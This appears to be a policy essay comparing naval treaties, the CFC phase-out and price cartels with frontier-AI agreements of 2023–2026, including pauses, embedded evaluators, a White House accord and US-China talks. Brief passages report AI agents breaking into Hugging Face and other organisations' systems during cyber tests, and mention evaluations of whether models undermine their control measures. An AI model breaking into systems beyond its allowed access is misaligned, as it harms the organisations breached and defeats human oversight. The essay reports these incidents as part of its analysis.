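Under the 1922 treaty, any one power could end the agreement for all five by giving two years' notice. This deterred only powers that preferred the limits to an open race. In Japan, a group of naval officers led by Admiral Katō Kanji wanted a fleet equal to the American one and had opposed the treaty from the start. The group gained influence in the early 1930s, and Japan gave notice in December 1934.

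When the five powers met again in London a year later, Japan demanded the same upper limit for everyone. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936. Two months later, Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the size of fleets. It had fewer signatories and weaker limits than the treaties of 1922 and 1930. It also lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but only if all the Washington powers joined. Japan didn't, so the limit went back to 16.

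An even smaller agreement, between Britain and Germany, also failed. In 1935 they agreed to limit the German navy to 35% of the British navy's tonnage, but Hitler renounced the deal in April 1939. A conference of about 60 states ended in 1934 without agreeing on general disarmament. Restraint therefore failed in the 1930s among two, five and about sixty states, but this doesn't show that size never matters. Agreements of any size would probably have failed because some governments intended to overturn the existing order.

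### The makers of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

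At first, concentration mainly helped the industry resist regulation. The producers still shared an interest in selling CFCs, so they paid jointly for research and lobbied for delay. In 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users against further regulation. Olson would have expected this, because a few large firms can easily share the cost of lobbying.

The United States nevertheless banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in the late 1970s, while European governments let their own producers continue. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market as a result.

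Having few producers also made it easier to measure the industry's output. Through their trade association, the companies set up a reliable system for reporting production. By the mid-1980s its figures showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. In 1986, a year after British scientists announced the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth would cause serious depletion. That September the company publicly supported international limits.

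Maxwell and Briscoe say that European producers suspected DuPont of having made a breakthrough in substitutes, and that they would at first accept only limits that let output keep growing. According to Smith (1998), members of the industry alliance felt betrayed. With so few competitors, each had reason to ask what another stood to gain from its sudden interest in restraint. Statistical evidence also suggests that output rose before the negotiations, because a country that had produced more could expect a higher starting point for its cuts. AI laboratories that expected a freeze at current levels would have the same reason to speed up first.

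In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) credits the industry's change of position with helping the treaty succeed.

### Why substitutes spoil the comparison

By 1986 DuPont was earning little from CFCs, because the loss of the aerosol market had left the industry with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only companies with large research budgets could make them. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy centre, companies developed and patented processes for making one family of substitutes in response to the 1974 warning. But DuPont stopped funding its own research into substitutes in the early 1980s, because customers wouldn't pay more while cheap CFCs remained on sale.

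A common rule solved that problem by taking the cheap product off the market. Restraint had been a sacrifice for the leading firms, but now it was likely to be profitable, so the dilemma in the payoff table largely disappeared. The number of producers had barely changed since they opposed regulation. Their concentration probably made the switch faster once it was profitable, but this case doesn't show whether a few firms would have given up a product that was still earning them large profits.

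The same treaty had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers found harder to replace. This suggests that good substitutes mattered more than the treaty's design.

The companies did cooperate voluntarily on one thing, toxicity testing. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* describes how eight producers, including DuPont, shared tests on a possible replacement. The tests would cost $2 million to $3 million, and the companies hoped that coordinating them would bring results in five years instead of six or seven. At the same time, they competed to develop the manufacturing process. AI laboratories could share safety tests on similar terms.

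SESMAD, a database of environmental case studies, records that no major producer has broken with the Montreal Protocol. Other producers did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising unnoticed since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. CFCs were once an advanced product that few companies could make, but decades later small factories could make them.

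### How long price cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of price cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across studies, and five years was typical. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others survived for decades. In 19 industries that historians had examined closely, the median was six years but the mean was 14, because a few cartels lasted so long. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

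Membership is a poor guide to which cartels lasted:

| Industry | Participants | Average life of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Railways in the US Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 years |
| Rayon | 2 | 8 years |
| Cement | 4 | 40 years |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 years |
| Electrical equipment | 40 | 8 years |
| Coal | 70–100 | 20 years |
| Beer in Sweden | 23–193 | 29 years |

Levenstein and Suslow give the number of participants for 18 of the 19 industries. Eight of these never had more than eight participants. The median industry's cartels lasted about seven and a half years, both among these eight and among the other ten. But three of the four industries whose cartels lasted more than 25 years on average were among the eight.

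Larger samples of cartels give no clearer answer. Among American cartels, 52% of the 79 with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 with more than ten. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size in so few cases. Another American study also found that cartels with more members lasted longer, but in Korean cases from 1989 to 2013, those with more members often broke up sooner.

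A cartel's market share was a more consistent predictor of how long it lasted. Three studies found that cartels with a larger share lasted longer. By analogy, an AI agreement among eight firms that cover nearly all frontier development may last longer than one between two firms that cover half of it.

Every international cartel prosecuted in the 1990s that had more than about six firms relied on a trade association or a government to organise it. This may explain why real cartels survive at sizes where student sellers in laboratory experiments stopped colluding, since the students had no association to collect their sales figures.

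### What breaks a cartel

In the industries that historians studied closely, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels. Disputes over terms ended about a quarter, war 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended fewer than one in ten. In broader surveys, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but that category combines secret breaches with open quarrels about market shares.

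A single major holdout could end a cartel. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted from January to November 1990 and collapsed because one major producer wouldn't raise its prices. But departures by minor members seem to do little harm. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave, and that cartels whose membership changed more often were less likely to break down.

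The cartels that lasted focused on monitoring. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so that no member could cut prices in secret. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members shared monthly sales figures, and a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a compensation scheme like this were significantly less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Threats may still be useful, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and members may retaliate only when a cartel is already failing. But the findings suggest that an AI agreement should have an easy way to correct small breaches before anyone resumes the race.

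Many cartels also improved with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade before forming a cartel in 1894 that lasted eight years. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, had a stronger association behind it and lasted fifty years.

### The agreements that never happened

These cases are a biased sample because they include only agreements that were reached, or pursued seriously enough to leave a record. Suppose 100 small groups and 100 large ones each want a cartel. Sixty of the small groups form one, but only ten of the large groups do, and every cartel lasts six years. A historian comparing durations would conclude that group size makes no difference, though a small group was six times as likely to get a deal at all. The ten large groups that formed cartels would also be unusual, perhaps because they had a strong trade association or a helpful government.

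Prosecution also affects which cartels appear in the record. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that large cartels may be overrepresented in American court records because they are easier to catch. Very small groups may not need a formal cartel, since two or three firms can keep prices high just by watching each other, which would leave nothing to prosecute. Both effects would make small groups look worse at cooperating than they are.

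High prices also keep weak firms in business, so a cartel may have many members *because* it succeeded. Cheating may look like a minor problem because parties that expect it rarely try for a deal, as Fearon argued about negotiations between states.

The record of treaties has a similar gap. Historians can study Geneva because the delegations met and argued for six weeks, but they have no comparable record of cases where governments thought a conference too hopeless to call. They can still compare the same actors at different times, as with the three navies in 1927 and 1930. That comparison shows that a small group may fail or succeed depending on what its members want and how they define a fair deal.

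### The closest match to frontier AI

The naval treaties are the best match for an agreement between the United States and China. The leading parties saw each other as possible enemies, each could wreck the deal alone, and the warships they limited were large, expensive and hard to hide. The Washington ratio shows that rivals who care about relative gains can accept unequal limits if they get something in return, as Japan did with the rule on bases. For AI, that might mean pairing a limit on data centres with a change in chip export controls.

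The comparison with naval treaties is weakest on timing. A battleship took about three years to build and stayed useful for twenty, whereas leads at the AI frontier are measured in months. Navies could tolerate a one-year delay in detecting violations, but the same delay could span several generations of AI models. Better algorithms are also harder to detect than an overweight cruiser was. The gain from cheating may be larger too, since some people in AI expect a single breakthrough to settle the balance of power permanently, which no admiral expected of one illegal battleship.

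Price cartels are a better guide than naval treaties to how new entrants might affect cooperation between AI developers. Few countries could build a modern battle fleet, and a new naval power needed many years to become a threat. AI developers who are several months behind can catch up quickly, and restraint by the leaders makes it easier for outsiders to compete, much as a cartel's high prices do.

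The ozone case is the least like AI today, because the firms that gave up CFCs had something more profitable to sell. The case would become more relevant if a common rule made customers pay more for safer models and the leading laboratories were best able to supply them. Until then, an agreement modelled on the naval treaties would need developers to report every few weeks, rather than once per ship as the treaties required, and would need a way to add new developers as they reach the frontier.

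## What frontier AI firms and states have agreed so far

AI developers and governments have made several agreements since 2023, with from two to 193 parties. None sets a common limit on the speed or scale of development. Most cover measures that should, in theory, be easiest to agree on, such as sharing information, testing models and warning one another of accidents. They are therefore weaker evidence about agreements that would require greater sacrifices.

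### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In its framework, each company would set the thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below these thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

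On paper, this is a stronger promise of restraint than anything a smaller group of firms has signed since. Each company set its own thresholds and no company's promise depended on another's, so there was little to bargain over and sixteen firms could agree about as easily as three.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted as a frontier safety policy. The 12 included all five American firms near the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), although xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were not on METR's list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese firms closest to the leaders, had not signed.

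Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google disagreed, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

A smaller group, made up of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. As with other research sharing, members still benefit even if a firm stays out. Having only four founders probably made the Forum quicker to set up, but it has no power over how fast its members develop AI.

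### Pausing alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

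Askell and colleagues predicted that a firm would be less willing to give up speed for safety in a close race. Anthropic's policy now explicitly makes slowing down for safety conditional on having a sufficient lead. That condition was hard to meet in September 2026, when Anthropic was less than a month ahead of OpenAI.

A condition like this also becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has a 30% chance of being close behind the leader at any given time. The leader would have a clear lead 70% of the time with one rival, but only 8% of the time with seven. In this respect, having fewer rivals makes restraint more likely, though one close rival is enough to prevent it.

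The naval powers had a similar escape clause in their 1930 treaty, which let them build more ships if new ships built by a country outside the treaty threatened them. But the treaty otherwise held them to fixed limits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each decide alone when their exceptions apply.

Both companies nevertheless paused some work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *pacing our model development*, the largest planned run of that training was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and testing continued. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk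 training for several weeks.

Each firm had its own accidents to deal with, which is enough to explain both pauses. Neither firm need have been responding to the other's restraint, which Gan's model predicts when there are two laboratories. Each firm probably also expected to gain from its own pause by avoiding further accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Olson would have expected a firm in that position to act alone.

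The companies also gave up little progress by pausing. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two weeks of progress is about half a point, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. The episode is consistent with the earlier estimate that the leaders could tolerate a pause of a few weeks, but it is little evidence of whether either would stop for six months. Rivals also had to rely mainly on what the two companies said about their own training.

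### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, firms to coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

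Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match that commitment. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the idea of pacing too. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

The small number of firms probably sped up this exchange. When two firms lead and one makes a public offer, everyone can see whether the other has matched it. But promises are easy to make, and the two companies have carried theirs out differently.

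Anthropic's programme began about a month later. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

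About two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its embedded assessments (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who worked inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

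Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than METR's with Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records relevant to four agreed questions |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
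| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Apollo's assessors face further restrictions when they talk to OpenAI staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so.

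Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

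The incomplete match is unsurprising, since nobody has defined the terms. "Employee-like access" could mean the access of a senior safety researcher or that of a contractor on one project. Anthropic had no agreement that it could accuse OpenAI of breaking, and its only obvious response would have been to reduce its own evaluators' access, which would have made Anthropic look worse.

Still, the evaluators partly solve the monitoring problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who can examine a model during training could detect such problems months sooner.

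The small number of firms makes outside assessment easier. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. These are half of the eight firms nearest the frontier. METR also works with both leading laboratories under the newer programmes, so it could become a shared inspector that lets each firm learn about a breach at the same time.

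The evaluators are not yet checking how fast any company is developing AI, though. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and a limit on training would depend on that information. The companies would also first have to agree on a limit, and on who would check it, since each currently chooses its own evaluators.

### The White House Accord

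On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Five of these companies are the only American firms within eight points of the leader on Epoch AI's index, and the sixth, Nvidia, is the main supplier of their chips.

The one-page text asks each company to adopt four layers of control:

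- It should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, especially in cyber-security, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- It should give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works.
- It should have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too.
- It should have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

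The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also has no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

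The small number of signatories may have helped the White House finish so quickly, but the Seoul commitments had nearly three times as many and were announced at a single summit. Neither agreement forces a company to give up much to its rivals. A president who invites companies to sign something in public also puts pressure on them, largely regardless of how many there are.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. The missing signatures did little harm, because an audit at Anthropic is still useful if Microsoft doesn't have one. They would weaken an agreement to slow down much more, since Microsoft and Amazon own much of the computing power on which others could train.

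On 15 September, before signing the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He later called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. His position may have helped keep a limit on the speed of AI development out of the text, because an agreement that needs every signature can't include terms that any signatory would reject. But Trump also opposed a slowdown, so it isn't possible to tell how much Zuckerberg's view mattered.

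Gan concludes from his race model that the Accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as before. He allows that audits could reduce the danger by making laboratories put more effort into safety. In his main scenario, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The laboratories offset part of the benefit by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

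These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, and his model doesn't measure how well audits work. For example, an auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to delay a release. But the argument that audits leave the incentive to race in place doesn't depend on the numbers.

The Accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. OpenAI described its evaluators as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators plausibly meet those commitments, but points out that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Stone and colleagues' model of narrow and broad coalitions suggests that an agreement six firms will sign is likely to require less of each than an exchange between the two most willing, and that once it exists, a firm can point to the lower standard.

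### Why firms can't simply agree to slow down

The Accord's signatories could have run into legal trouble if they had agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because customers benefit when firms compete to offer lower prices or better products. If firms jointly delayed the next generation of AI models, customers would lose some of that competition, even if the firms had good reasons for the delay.

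American courts treat agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up markets as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Market share matters because customers can buy from someone else if two small firms agree to delay a product, but not if every leading laboratory does. A restraint agreement therefore becomes both more effective and more legally suspect as it covers more of the frontier.

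Regulators have acted against agreements about technology as well as prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Chinese law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products.

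Unlike the carmakers, which were holding back cleaner technology, AI laboratories would be holding back something they consider dangerous. But a safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that firms can't defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

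Joint research and common standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which qualifying research ventures and standards work receive the more lenient rule-of-reason treatment. The act also reduces the potential damages for participants that notify the government. This may be one reason firms have built forums and testing standards together but made their promises about pausing separately. Even so, Gan cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

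The Accord is voluntary, so it cannot exempt its signatories from antitrust law. Congress could, as it did temporarily in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber-attacks. The Defense Production Act might also protect signatories, because it gives firms a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for AI companies, the government would have to find a threat to national defence, and the president would have to want the agreement.

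An exemption carries its own risk, since firms allowed to discuss the pace of development might also discuss prices. The experiments and cartel cases give good reason to take this risk seriously when there are only a few firms. Gan suggests the law could treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says his model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

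Firms have two options that are legally safer than agreeing among themselves to slow down. Each can slow down on its own, or they can jointly ask the government to impose a limit. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a new rule, and if Congress then required every firm to slow down, the firms would be obeying a law rather than making a pact. Competition law thus shifts the problem of coordinating a slowdown from eight firms to two governments.

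### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have moved quickly on matters that require them to give up little. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). In September their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

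Only two delegations had to agree, and both wanted the summit to produce a visible result. They had also chosen problems on which their interests largely coincide. Neither side falls behind the other if a terrorist fails to obtain a powerful model. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when the parties aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States and China used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it an AI dialogue, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributes the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to the American side. The difference may be only branding, because Trump has ordered American agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. It would matter more if the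 two governments negotiated a limit, since they would have to define which systems it covered.

Progress on carrying out the September announcement has been slower. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold the dialogue by November. In mid-November, Bessent said the two sides had begun the work but were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that they would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet for the third time that year.

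In Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent disclosed the agreement in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session there. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that agreement in their published accounts of the meeting.

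Neither government can check the other's compliance with any of this. The incident channel depends on a government choosing to report its own accident, which might reveal how advanced its systems are. An outsider also can't easily tell whether an officer really considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. Having only two parties makes it obvious whom to suspect of a violation, but doesn't help prove that one occurred.

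American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. A change of government in one country can end a two-party process, whereas a larger forum can usually continue if one member loses interest.

Trump's refusal to slow down limits what the new dialogue can achieve. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported, although he also said that "we have to watch it". No agreement among states could meaningfully limit frontier AI development without the United States. His refusal also rules out a domestic limit for now, which leaves American firms with little legal protection if they slow down together.

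Trump may simply prefer the race to a deal, rather than be holding out for better terms. Fearon's work suggests that this is hard to judge from outside, because a leader would say the race suits him in either case. It is also untested whether China would accept a verified limit. If Washington wanted one, it could offer to loosen its chip controls, and it has already licensed some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200.

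The US government has dealt with the laboratories one at a time, which is feasible because there are so few of them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. An order Trump signed in June creates a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. None of these arrangements requires a laboratory to wait for a rival or makes its restraint conditional on anyone else's.

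### Larger groups of states

The G7 and the United Nations also discussed AI in the summer of 2026, and neither agreed to limit development. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe their meetings and several others. Set beside the smaller agreements, they give a rough comparison by size:

| Group | Parties | What they agreed about AI | Limit on speed or scale |
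|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 governments | Dialogue and incident channel | None |
| White House Accord | 6 firms | Internal controls and outside audits | None |
| G7 at Évian, June | 7 governments | Mainly protections for children | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 firms | Published safety frameworks | Only what each firm sets for itself |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 governments | To found a Chinese-led organisation | None |
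| Pax Silica joint statement, June | 35 governments | A pro-growth approach to AI | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July | 193 governments | To keep talking in 2027 | None |

The top and bottom of the last column look similar, which suggests that small size isn't enough to produce restraint. Most of these groups never considered a limit. They also differ in membership and aims as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size has no effect.

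The G7 is small, but it doesn't include China. Its members could still have made progress on reporting, because they already had the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework under which AI developers describe their safety practices. Ministers updated it in May, but the leaders' texts in June didn't mention it. The seven allied governments met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lunch, and they agreed more readily on safeguards for children than on anything that would constrain the companies.

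Every government affected by AI had a seat at the United Nations meeting in Geneva, including the American and Chinese governments, but they disagreed about its purpose. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Bargaining theory would predict such varied priorities among 193 parties, though the American position would have been an obstacle in a group of any size.

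The larger process also took longer to start. Governments committed to it in September 2024 and first met in July 2026. But it gave countries that don't build frontier models a chance to say what they feared from those models, which the talks between Washington and Beijing do not. The UN's scientific panel reported to the same meeting and has a three-year mandate, but the governments' dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.
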